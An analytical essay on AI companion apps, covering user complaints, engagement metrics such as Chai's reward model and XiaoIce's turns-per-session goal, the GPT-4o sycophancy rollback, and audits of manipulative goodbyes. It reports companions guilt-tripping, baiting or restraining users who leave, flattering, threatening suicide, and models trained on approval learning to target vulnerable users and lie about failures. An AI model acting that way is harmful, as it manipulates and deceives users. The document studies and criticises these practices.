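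The faults fell into four overlapping groups. Functional failures, such as login errors, appeared in 3,126 records, unnatural language in 2,868, failure to follow context in 1,800, and lost progress in 866. The word "scripted" occurred 1,378 times. Some users described companions that kept asking about relatives who had died. These users evidently expected a companion to be reachable, to sound spontaneous and to remember what they had confided.

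Vidler and Middleweek also report that 7,032 of the records, almost exactly half, contain the language of intimacy, such as "I love" or "best friend". They call this the dominant feature of the community. However, they used intimacy terms as one of the categories for selecting records, so a post could qualify without mentioning a fault. By subtraction, about 8,000 records mention a fault, and only 976 of these, roughly 12%, also contain intimacy terms. That figure is uncertain because a keyword search for "I love" also matches posts about other things, such as an avatar's new hairstyle.

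Records with both kinds of term had a slightly more positive tone than those with fault terms alone (0.080 against 0.055, on a scale from −1 to 1). Vidler and Middleweek interpret this as love mixed with grief. But their software scores tone using a list of emotional words in which "love" is positive, so the way they chose the records could alone produce the difference.

The study is therefore good evidence of what some users expected, but not of how many felt attached. It also ends before companions commonly ran on today's fluent language models. Complaints about scripted replies are probably rarer now, but users may expect better memory from a companion that converses well. Vidler and Middleweek suggest ranking faults by the emotional harm they do, so that a company would fix the loss of a user's shared history before a limit on customisation. That seems sensible however many users feel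 attached.

### Adult autonomy and protection

Many adults want companions that argue, provoke or play villains, and a rule that blocks every cruel line would spoil fiction they have chosen. In the complaints that Xiao and colleagues collected, users describe filters, deleted messages and forced resets as disruptive. Minion's users liked deciding for themselves when to ask for help. But a user may not recognise that a controlling character is wearing them down, or may be too attached to it to ask for help.

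A rule against companions making users feel guilty for leaving protects users' autonomy. Protection and autonomy conflict when an adult knowingly wants something that may be harmful, such as a jealous partner character who begs them to stay. A reasonable compromise is to allow such a character but guarantee a way out of the fiction. Xiao and colleagues recommend a clear channel for stepping out of character, which the system must respect. Participants had already improvised one with "OOC" (out of character) notes, though a companion could ignore them.

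Children need stricter limits because their consent to an AI companion carries less weight. To apply those limits, a company must find out which users are children. This usually means collecting more information about everyone, so protecting children reduces other users' privacy.

### Warmth, honesty and whether the bond is a deception

A companion can be open about being an AI and still mislead people. "I missed you all day" implies that something went on between conversations, when the model was not running for that user. "You were nervous about Tuesday's interview. How did it go?" is just as warm and makes no false claim. Designers can often make a companion both warm and honest by having it pay attention to the user's life, but this does not work when a user asks, "Do you love me?" and hopes for a yes.

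This tension stems from a disagreement about whether a deep bond with an AI can be good at all. *Authenticity In The Age Of AI* (Lopez Torres, 2024), a study of people in relationships with companions, argues that it can. Many users seek out companions because they differ from humans, so asking whether the relationship is real or simulated misses what they value in it. Lopez Torres also cites Johanna Seibt and colleagues, who argue that people sometimes perceive a machine's own, non-human social abilities without necessarily imagining human ones. On this view, a user who knows that the companion is software and finds comfort in its replies has made no mistake, and both the comfort and the grief when the relationship ends are real. People also draw comfort from diaries and novels, and don't call them deceptive for being unable to return affection.

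The opposing case goes back to Sherry Turkle, who wrote in 2007 that digital companions able to express emotion would bring "a crisis of authenticity". The strongest version of this argument doesn't depend on users being mistaken about what a companion is. One of the people Fan and colleagues interviewed held a virtual wedding with an AI companion, knew that it had no self-awareness, and was still deeply hurt by its remarks. A company can therefore exploit users' emotional responses even when they believe nothing false. Xiao and colleagues add that a companion cannot do its part in repairing a relationship. It has nothing to lose in a quarrel, may forget what the two agreed, and will apologize on request without anyone becoming accountable. A diary has the same limits, but they matter more in a companion because it tells users that it loves them.

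Much therefore depends on whether a good bond must be mutual. If it must, every deep bond with a present-day companion is defective, however pleasant. If comfort and self-understanding are enough, some of these bonds are good, and the objection applies only to companies that abuse them. The second view seems more plausible for a user whose life is otherwise going well, because it is hard to say what that person has lost. It is less convincing for someone who gives up mutual relationships for a companion.

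A design team can act without settling whether bonds with AI companions are valuable. Both defenders and critics of these bonds can reject statements that work only by making users feel responsible for a companion's needs, defenders because such statements corrupt something valuable and critics because they deepen a deception. Goodbyes are an obvious place to apply a rule against such statements, since some commercial apps use them to press people to stay.

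### A goodbye, from value to test

Suppose an outsider in a workshop writes a scenario in which a woman says good night and her AI companion replies that it will be lonely without her. The team could turn its objection to this reply into a value hierarchy and add a test.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy |
| Norm | Leaving carries no pressure |
| Requirement | After a goodbye, the companion sends one closing reply with no guilt, hook or question |
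| Test | 200 scripted farewells before each release, with no failures allowed |

The terms need definitions that two raters would apply in the same way. Guilt is any suggestion that leaving hurts the companion or lets it down. A hook is a reason to stay that the companion introduces after the goodbye, such as a secret it is about to reveal. A question is anything that asks for an answer. "Good night, and good luck with the interview" passes, but "Good night! Will you tell me about it tomorrow?" fails because it asks a question. Many users would find that question charming, but the team accepts losing it because a rule that allowed charming questions would be much harder to check.

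The requirement also needs an exception for goodbyes that suggest suicide, where a single cheerful reply would be dangerous. Emotional safety should take priority in these cases, and the team needs a separate requirement and test for them. For jealous characters in role-play, the original requirement could apply as soon as the user says goodbye out of character.

To build the test, the team might write 20 ways of leaving, from "good night" to "my bus is here", and place each in ten conversations. Some conversations should be affectionate, and some should break off mid-argument. Raters then mark every reply, as Nguyen and colleagues' raters did.

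Even if all 200 replies pass, the true failure rate could be well above zero. If the companion fails in a proportion p of farewells, and each trial is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For 200 trials, solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0149, or about 1.5%. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

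A companion that handles a million goodbyes a day could therefore pass the test and still pressure up to about 15,000 people daily. The team would need about 3,000 farewells without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%. It also must not keep repeating the test until the companion passes. A companion that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 200 farewells without a failure, but about a 51% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

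The calculation covers only farewells like those in the script, and the 200 are not fully independent, because ten of them share each wording. Real users also leave in unscripted ways, in other languages, or after a year of affectionate conversation that the companion has stored in its memory. A companion could also pass every trial and still pressure users at other times, by sending "I can't stop thinking about you" an hour after the goodbye or by starting a gripping story whenever a user seems about to go. To detect both, the team would have to extend the test to later notifications and the messages before the goodbye.

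Raters also can't tell how a reply feels to the person who receives it. A closing line they score as neutral may seem cold to someone who is grieving, or reproachful to someone who already feels guilty. To find out, the team would have to interview users and, with their consent, read a sample of their real goodbyes. Users who agree may not be typical, and they are likely to withhold their most private conversations.

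## How engagement metrics shape a companion's behaviour

A company can adopt a sound rule for how its companion responds to goodbyes and still end up with one that clings to users. The company's income depends on use, so its staff measure use. They then train the model to increase it, or they run an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, and release the version people use more. Either way, the replies shift towards whatever keeps people typing, even if nobody at the company intends this.

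### The measures and the money

A turn is usually one message from the user and the reply to it. Conversation turns per session is the average number of turns before the user stops, and session length is the average number of minutes. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who use the product on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

Lifetime value, the total a company expects to earn from one customer, converts retention into money. If a subscriber brings in m dollars a month after costs, and a fraction c of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/c months, so

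lifetime value = m / c

At $5 a month and 10% monthly churn, a subscriber brings in an average of $50. Cutting churn to 5% doubles that to $100, even if users send no more messages than before.

*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that designers of information systems treat turns per session as a sign of short-term engagement and sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement. The two measures can give opposite results, since someone who has one four-hour conversation and never comes back scores high on the first and low on the second.

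### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft designed XiaoIce explicitly as a companion and released it in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn the system observes the state of the dialogue, picks a skill or a reply, and receives a reward based on the user's response. The goal was to maximise the expected number of turns per session, and sessions reached an average of 23 turns.

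The designers knew that a chatbot could score well on this measure with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can add turns without giving the user anything. They therefore averaged it over one to six months of conversations with millions of people, reasoning that few would return to a dull chatbot. They also kept skills that shorten conversations, such as booking tickets, because they expected usefulness to build trust.

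Averaging engagement over a long period penalises dullness, but it cannot distinguish people who return because they enjoy the company from people who return because they have nobody else. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their success with a user who, after about nine weeks, preferred XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on the system, lists a single session of 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, about one turn every 15 seconds, and presents such sessions as proof of XiaoIce's value to users. A designer who started from users' autonomy or emotional safety would have wanted to know whether that person was all right.

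### Chai's reward model

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research used an engagement metric to choose its chatbots' replies. Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so the team labelled each reply by what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking, but not if they pressed the button for a different reply. The team then trained a reward model, a smaller language model that predicts these labels, on 50 million partial conversations.

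The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. When the reward model predicts continuation, the rule is

r* = argmax P(user continues | h, r), for r in {r₁, …, r_N}

Here h is the conversation so far, N is the number of drafts, and "argmax" picks the draft with the highest predicted probability. The method changes which replies users see without changing the chatbot itself.

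The team compared three reward models with an unassisted chatbot over thirty days, giving each a separate group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%. The paper's abstract links this gain to conversations "up to 70%" longer, but in the retention test the group with the best retention talked only 16.8% longer.

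The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so conversation length was a poor guide even to Chai's commercial goal. Conversation length also seems to be a poor guide to what users say they like. When the team trained a reward model to predict top star ratings, conversations grew by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. However, 84% of ratings were already the top rating, so the model had little to learn from. None of these tests measured whether users were better off.

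### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Chai soon went beyond choosing among drafts and, according to its own timeline, trained the chatbot itself in May 2023 to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". Chai reports a 15% engagement gain from a new training method in March 2025. That November it began work on larger models to increase "user revenue and screentime", and it says both rose by 25% in December. The timeline includes no measure of users' well-being.

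In a 2025 funding announcement, Chai said that its average session had risen from 60 to 90 minutes since January 2024, surpassing YouTube and Instagram, while daily users rose from 800,000 to 2 million. A Chai press release (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million in July. These are promotional figures, and better models or new kinds of users could explain part of the growth, but they show that Chai expected investors to welcome longer sessions.

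Other companies have disclosed their user numbers and sources of income. MiniMax, which makes Talkie, reported in its share prospectus that its products averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 1.77 million paying users. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users, charged $9.99 a month for premium features and had begun selling advertisements, according to AiNews' *Character.AI weighs sale or new funding amid legal and cost pressures*. Chai has been unusually open about its training, so its methods may not be typical of the industry.

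### How a guilt-laden reply wins

Suppose a user types that it's time for bed, and a companion that uses Chai's rule drafts four replies. The probabilities below are invented.

| Draft reply | Predicted chance that the user continues |
|---|---|
| "Good night, and good luck with the interview." | 6% |
| "Sleep well! What time do you have to be up?" | 22% |
| "Wait, there's something I never told you." | 34% |
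| "Oh. I suppose I'll just sit here on my own, then." | 41% |

The app sends the last one because the reward model gives it a high score. People in the training data often answered reproachful messages, if only to write "don't be sad, I'll be back tomorrow". In the simplest version of Chai's labelling, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends any further message, whether out of interest or to apologise. No one had to write the guilt into the persona, since Chai had fine-tuned its early chatbot on novels, where characters say such things fairly often.

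Blocking this reply would not solve the problem, because the rule would choose the cliffhanger instead. If the team blocked that too, it would choose the question. It would choose the calm goodbye only if the team blocked every other draft.

### Why a good proxy fails under strong selection

In ordinary use, whether people keep talking is a reasonable proxy for whether a conversation is good, because they carry on when replies are interesting or kind and leave when they are dull. A few replies keep people talking by pressuring them instead, but these are too rare to make the proxy unreliable. But a system that selects strongly for replies that keep people talking will favour the ones that use pressure.

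In a toy model of this effect, each draft has a quality between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely, and 2% of drafts also apply pressure worth 10 points. The proxy score is quality plus pressure, and the benefit to the user is quality minus pressure. Before selection, drafts' scores and benefits have a correlation of 0.62, which most analysts would find encouraging. The app then picks the highest-scoring draft.

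| Drafts per reply | Chance of sending a pressuring reply | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 8% | 7.0 |
| 16 | 28% | 5.5 |
| 64 | 73% | −0.2 |

Choosing among four drafts helps users because it mostly removes dull replies, but choosing among 64 leaves them worse off than no selection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

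Few apps would pay to draft 64 replies and pick the best, but retraining can have the same effect. Suppose a company picks the best reply from each set of four and trains a new model to reproduce those choices. Picking the best of four from the new model then matches picking the best of 16 from the original, and a third round matches picking the best of 64. Irvine and colleagues proposed a similar loop, called a "data fly-wheel", that would use recent conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

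The reversal depends on the toy model's assumptions. If pressure were weak, or quality had no ceiling, stronger selection could keep helping users. But a company can't tell which case it is in from early tests alone, because the first round of selection benefits users even in the toy model.

### Training on approval

Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can teach it to encourage harmful behaviour, even though ratings seem a safer target than continued conversation because they record the user's opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. The model gave sound advice at first but learned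 within a few rounds of training to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval overall. The descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, but the model still learned to target them without this hint. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about them. A companion with months of stored memories would have far more information about its user than these models had.

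The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Filtering out bad examples with a second language model often helped more. In a setting where the chatbot had failed to book a ticket, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about the failure, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, just as a cliffhanger replaces guilt in the example above once guilt is blocked.

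The targeted models also scored no worse than the original on tests of flattery and toxicity. A companion could therefore pass a test of 200 scripted farewells from typical users and still pressure the few who are easiest to persuade to stay. To catch this, testers would need scripts that include lonely and dependent users, with the kind of history a real companion would have stored about them.

Williams and colleagues did not test real people, and they kept conversations to one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. Their experiments show that optimising for approval can produce targeted manipulation, but do not show how common it is in commercial products.

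### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with real users. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests looked good and users in A/B tests liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too readily, and it released the update despite the testers' concerns. The rollout finished on 25 April. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

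Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the version of ChatGPT that won A/B testing, known internally as HH, also made users in the test more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going.

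The two accounts explain the cause somewhat differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI says that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In both accounts, OpenAI gave good user metrics more weight than a correct human judgement.

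OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B test results look good. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it used feedback. GPT-5, released that month, was less validating, and a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model the company had restored in April was also too sycophantic.

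Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Although OpenAI had changed its training and launch rules, an accompanying memo still set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Do manipulated users leave?

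One reply to these worries is that manipulation is bad for business. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) tells users, "Our goals are aligned with yours", on the grounds that people will keep subscribing if ChatGPT helps them. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do, and it tracks return visits as a sign of usefulness. Zhou and colleagues made a similar argument about XiaoIce. The GPT-4o episode gives this view some support, since users complained immediately and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

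However, the sycophantic model had done well on return visits, which OpenAI treats as evidence of usefulness. Users also caught the problem because it was blatant. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. If a companion became slightly harder to leave each month, users would have nothing so obvious to complain about.

Losses from a small group can also go unnoticed in overall retention figures. If a change harms 2% of an app's million users and half of those harmed quit, the company loses 10,000 people. But if the same change keeps 29,400 of the other 980,000 users (3%) from leaving, the company's dashboard shows a net gain of 19,400. The company would have to look separately at vulnerable users to notice the harm.

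Some evidence suggests that people keep using companions even when use goes badly. In a follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that those who were more engaged at first tended to remain so, and that this sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being later. The indirect associations were small, between −0.02 and −0.03, and the study was observational, so unhappy people may have kept using the app more.

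Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, call the conflict an "engagement-wellbeing paradox". They accept that making something people value benefits both company and user up to a point, but argue that their interests diverge when deeper attachment raises retention while harming the user. This seems right, because competition can correct faults that users notice and can easily escape, but dependence is hard to notice from the inside and hard to escape. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye may fall between the two, since some people will resent it and others will stay to apologise.

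### Subscriptions, advertising and public benefit companies

With a flat subscription, heavy use can cost the company money. If each reply costs half a cent to generate, a subscriber who pays $10 a month and receives 2,000 replies, about 67 a day, brings in nothing after costs. The most profitable subscriber rarely chats and never cancels, so the company is tempted to make cancelling painful, for example by having the companion plead with the user to stay or by withholding their shared history.

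Most apps also have a free version, which brings back the incentive to lengthen use. Sacra's *Character.AI* explains that sustained engagement often leads to subscriptions because heavy users run into the limits of the free service. Talkie also sells in-app tokens, which can tie income more directly to activity.

Advertising is the revenue model that most directly rewards time in the app. It also makes advertisers the company's customers, and their interests may differ from the user's. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* argues that clearly labelled advertisements are valuable to people "close to a decision". That is plausible for someone choosing a hotel, but advertising is more troubling when a companion knows that the user is lonely and has just been paid.

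A public benefit company can earn money in any of these ways, but its directors are legally required to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. This gives them more legal room to give up revenue for users' sake, though it does not determine which metric they use. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the same month as the Code Orange memo.

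A subscription with a short free trial and easy cancellation probably creates the weakest pressure to prolong use. It may also bring in less money than a large free app, and some companies have little to spare. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that Character.AI's costs far exceeded its revenue before it filed for bankruptcy, even though it had both subscriptions and advertising.

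### Other things a company could optimise

One alternative is to measure whether people use a companion as they would want to on reflection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* distinguishes serving a person's immediate desires from serving their wishes about those desires, as when someone craves a cigarette but wants to quit. A company could ask users at a quiet moment how much they want to use the companion and what for, then track the share of weeks in which their use matched their answer. This would cost little to run but be easy to game, because the company picks the wording and the default answer, and a persuasive companion could talk someone into wanting to use it more. Asking outside the chat and keeping earlier answers for comparison would make such manipulation easier to detect.

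Delayed well-being surveys come closer to measuring what matters. A company could give two groups different versions of the companion and ask everyone a month or more later about their mood, loneliness and contact with other people. The main difficulty is that these surveys need many responses. Each group needs roughly 16/d² answers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations, small for one person but important across millions, requires about 6,400 answers per group, or 64,000 invitations per group if one person in ten responds.

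Such surveys can also mislead if the company questions only the users who remain, because a version that drives unhappy people away will appear to improve well-being. The company has to survey everyone it assigned to each version, including those who quit. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* recommends combining records of natural use with controlled experiments, because the records show how people behave and the experiments can establish cause and effect.

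A survey answer given weeks later is a poor signal for training individual replies, because it doesn't show which of a thousand messages helped or hurt. Checklist ratings, like those used for the climate-course chatbots, are available quickly and apply to single replies. But the booking experiment suggests that a model trained to satisfy a checklist may learn to cause harm that the checklist doesn't cover.

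The most workable arrangement is probably to train on checklist ratings and use delayed surveys to decide which version to release. Keeping the survey results out of training gives the model less opportunity to learn to game them. The company would also have to exclude predicted continuation from the training signal and be willing to reject a version that retains more users but leaves people lonelier.

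## Conversational tactics that hold users

A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into acting against their own interests, such as a cookie notice that takes one click to accept and six to refuse. A relational dark pattern does this by using a person's impulse to care for a relationship. For example, when a user says good night, an AI companion might reply that it can't bear to be alone, which pressures the user much as a clinging friend would. Researchers have counted such replies in commercial apps and tested their effects on people.

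### How six apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied goodbyes because they show clearly that a user wants to stop. To find out how often people say goodbye to chatbots, the team first searched old conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Users had said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of about 23,000 conversations from the wellness app Flourish and an earlier experiment on loneliness. The share passed 50% in very long conversations, although a long conversation is more likely to contain one of the expressions for any reason.

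For the audit, a language model played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list. The team ran 200 of these conversations on each of six apps, starting afresh each time so that no companion could draw on an earlier one. Two authors then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | What the testers talked to |
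|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Replika | 62 (31%) | A new profile each time |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) | Fresh conversations, opened automatically |
| Flourish | 0 | Fresh conversations, opened automatically |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish and 31.2% with it. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gave 43%. The revised abstract gives 37%, which matches the counts, but "nearly half" remains in the closing discussion. The average gives every app equal weight, so it doesn't measure a typical user's chance of getting such a reply.

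De Freitas advises Flourish and holds shares in the company behind it. The team had predicted that Flourish, a public benefit company focused on well-being, would not manipulate users, and included it as a contrast. Finding no manipulation in 200 goodbyes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, but the gap between Flourish and the other apps is still far too wide to be chance. However, the coding involved judgement and the coders were authors, so it would be better if a team with no stake in Flourish repeated the comparison.

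De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, used in 34% of the replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion said or implied that leaving would hurt it (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), or offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hadn't seen (16%). In 13%, it acted as though the user could not leave without its permission, for instance by describing itself grabbing the user's wrist. In 3%, it carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

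Not everyone would call all of these tactics manipulative. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" at the door. Excluding replies that use only this tactic would lower the average for the five apps to between 25% and 27% of goodbyes, which is still a large share.

### What the replies do to people

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In their main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the team had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to choose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation with a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

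The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which other participants read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

| Jessie's reply | Messages after the goodbye | Seconds after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
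| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics prolonged the conversation, and the hook did so by far the most. The increase, given in the abstract as "up to 14×", sounds enormous partly because the starting point was so low, with at least three-quarters of the people who received a neutral farewell sending nothing more. The hook added 82 seconds and three or four messages of about five words each. For someone who says good night to a companion every evening, that would come to roughly eight hours a year, but nobody has tested whether the hook keeps working on the same person.

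Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt when the reply arrived, and how keen they had been to continue for fun. The team used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a particular feeling. The estimate is the reply's effect on the feeling multiplied by the feeling's association with staying longer. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect. Under every tactic, anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick rebuke and left. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, which makes the tactics harder to defend.

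Guilt didn't explain any of the effects either. De Freitas and colleagues had thought it might not, since people have little reason to feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago.

The mediation results are weaker evidence than the increase in messages. The team randomised Jessie's replies but could not randomise participants' feelings, and participants rated those feelings after any extra conversation, which may have affected their ratings. Curiosity also seems to explain little of the hook's effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 US adults, it accounted for 6 or 7 seconds and about 0.3 messages, which is less than a tenth of the hook's total effect if that effect was similar to before.

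Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 43% of them participants responded courteously, and in 75% they said again that they were leaving. When Jessie asked one person whether it mattered to them at all, they assured it that it had been "more than enough". A promise to say one more thing also leaves the conversation unfinished, and many people would ask what the thing was before leaving.

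The further experiment also compared people who had chatted for five minutes with people who had chatted for 15. The hook worked equally well on both groups, so it does not seem to need an established relationship, though 15 minutes is too short to form much of one. The team did not run this comparison with guilt, the tactic most likely to depend on a relationship.

The participants also differed from real users in that they had not decided to leave. The researchers told them to say goodbye, and people who are being paid for their time may feel they should wait and see what happens next. A real user in a hurry might ignore the hook, whereas one who has talked to the same companion for a year might find a plea much harder to ignore. The audit is similarly limited because it shows how the apps treat a new user after four exchanges, and does not measure what a companion with a long memory would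 write.

### Which tactics put people off

In the experiment on quitting, 1,137 US adults read a short exchange from a fictional app called Companiona. Restraint and neglect damaged the company most. Compared with a neutral reply, they made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to answer also made people more inclined to quit and to warn others. The hook had no significant effect on any of these measures or on ratings of the company's liability.

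Those liability ratings should be read with some caution. Even the neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", scored 58 out of 100, compared with 76 for both restraint and neglect. Something besides the goodbye evidently affected people's ratings, perhaps a general distrust of companion apps. All the measures also record what people said they would do about a fictional company.

*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when an app uses a hook. His team's data suggest something slightly different, that people notice the hook, at least when reading it, but tolerate it. Participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but this did not make them want to leave.

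Users may still benefit from noticing manipulation. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research for a webinar, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. A company cannot be expected to help users notice it. If the company tracks only cancellations, it will learn to drop pleading messages and keep the ones that arouse curiosity, which hold people longest and lead to the fewest cancellations.

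### Tactics outside the goodbye

Most conversations contain no goodbye, and companions can hold people in many other ways. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Six participants had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups.

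They call the first group "manufacturing intimacy". Companions flirted unprompted, proposed, or claimed to be real. One woman was lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of the place. The companion recommended a nearby restaurant and later said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was invented but still felt less alone.

Another participant's relationship began when Claude ended an essay for her with an acknowledgement. Chen and Hiniker give the wording as "Thanks to my human partner". *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes the same incident but gives the phrase as "my human romantic partner". "Partner" alone could easily mean a collaborator, so whether the chatbot made an advance or the user read one into an ordinary courtesy depends on which wording is correct. The chat excerpts are valuable because remembered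 dialogue can't settle a point like that.

The second group, "fostering co-dependency", includes asking for care, promising to be always available, and ending every turn with a question. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it and would not accept her answer. Some of the examples are more ambiguous. One companion told a user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, and added, "But until then, you always have me", which could be read as encouraging her to meet people or to keep relying on the companion.

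In the third group, "violating relational boundaries", companions insulted users, turned ordinary conversations sexual after users had told them to stop, or started jealous arguments. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, so she had to pay to reconcile.

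Chen and Hiniker use these accounts to define "relationship-based deceptive patterns", their term for relational dark patterns. They argue that such patterns are especially powerful because they draw on the instincts people use to build good relationships, such as making up after a quarrel or answering one confidence with another.

Sixteen interviews can show that these behaviours occur on several platforms and how they feel to users, but not how common they are. Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media, partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The absence of a behaviour is also weak evidence that it doesn't occur, because even a random sample of 16 users has a 44% chance of missing a behaviour that affects one user in 20.

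Hiniker and colleagues add two sources: the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI personas. They describe seven patterns: baiting users into arguments, manufacturing intimacy, soliciting care, excessive validation, endless coaxing, isolating users from other people, and gaslighting, which means making users doubt their own thoughts. For each pattern, they name the social instinct it exploits, how a company could make money from it, and the harm it might do. Their account of how companies could make money is partly conjecture. They observed a paywall after an argument, but they only imagine a company charging for a companion's deepest secrets. The list does not independently confirm Chen and Hiniker's findings, because it also draws on interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI.

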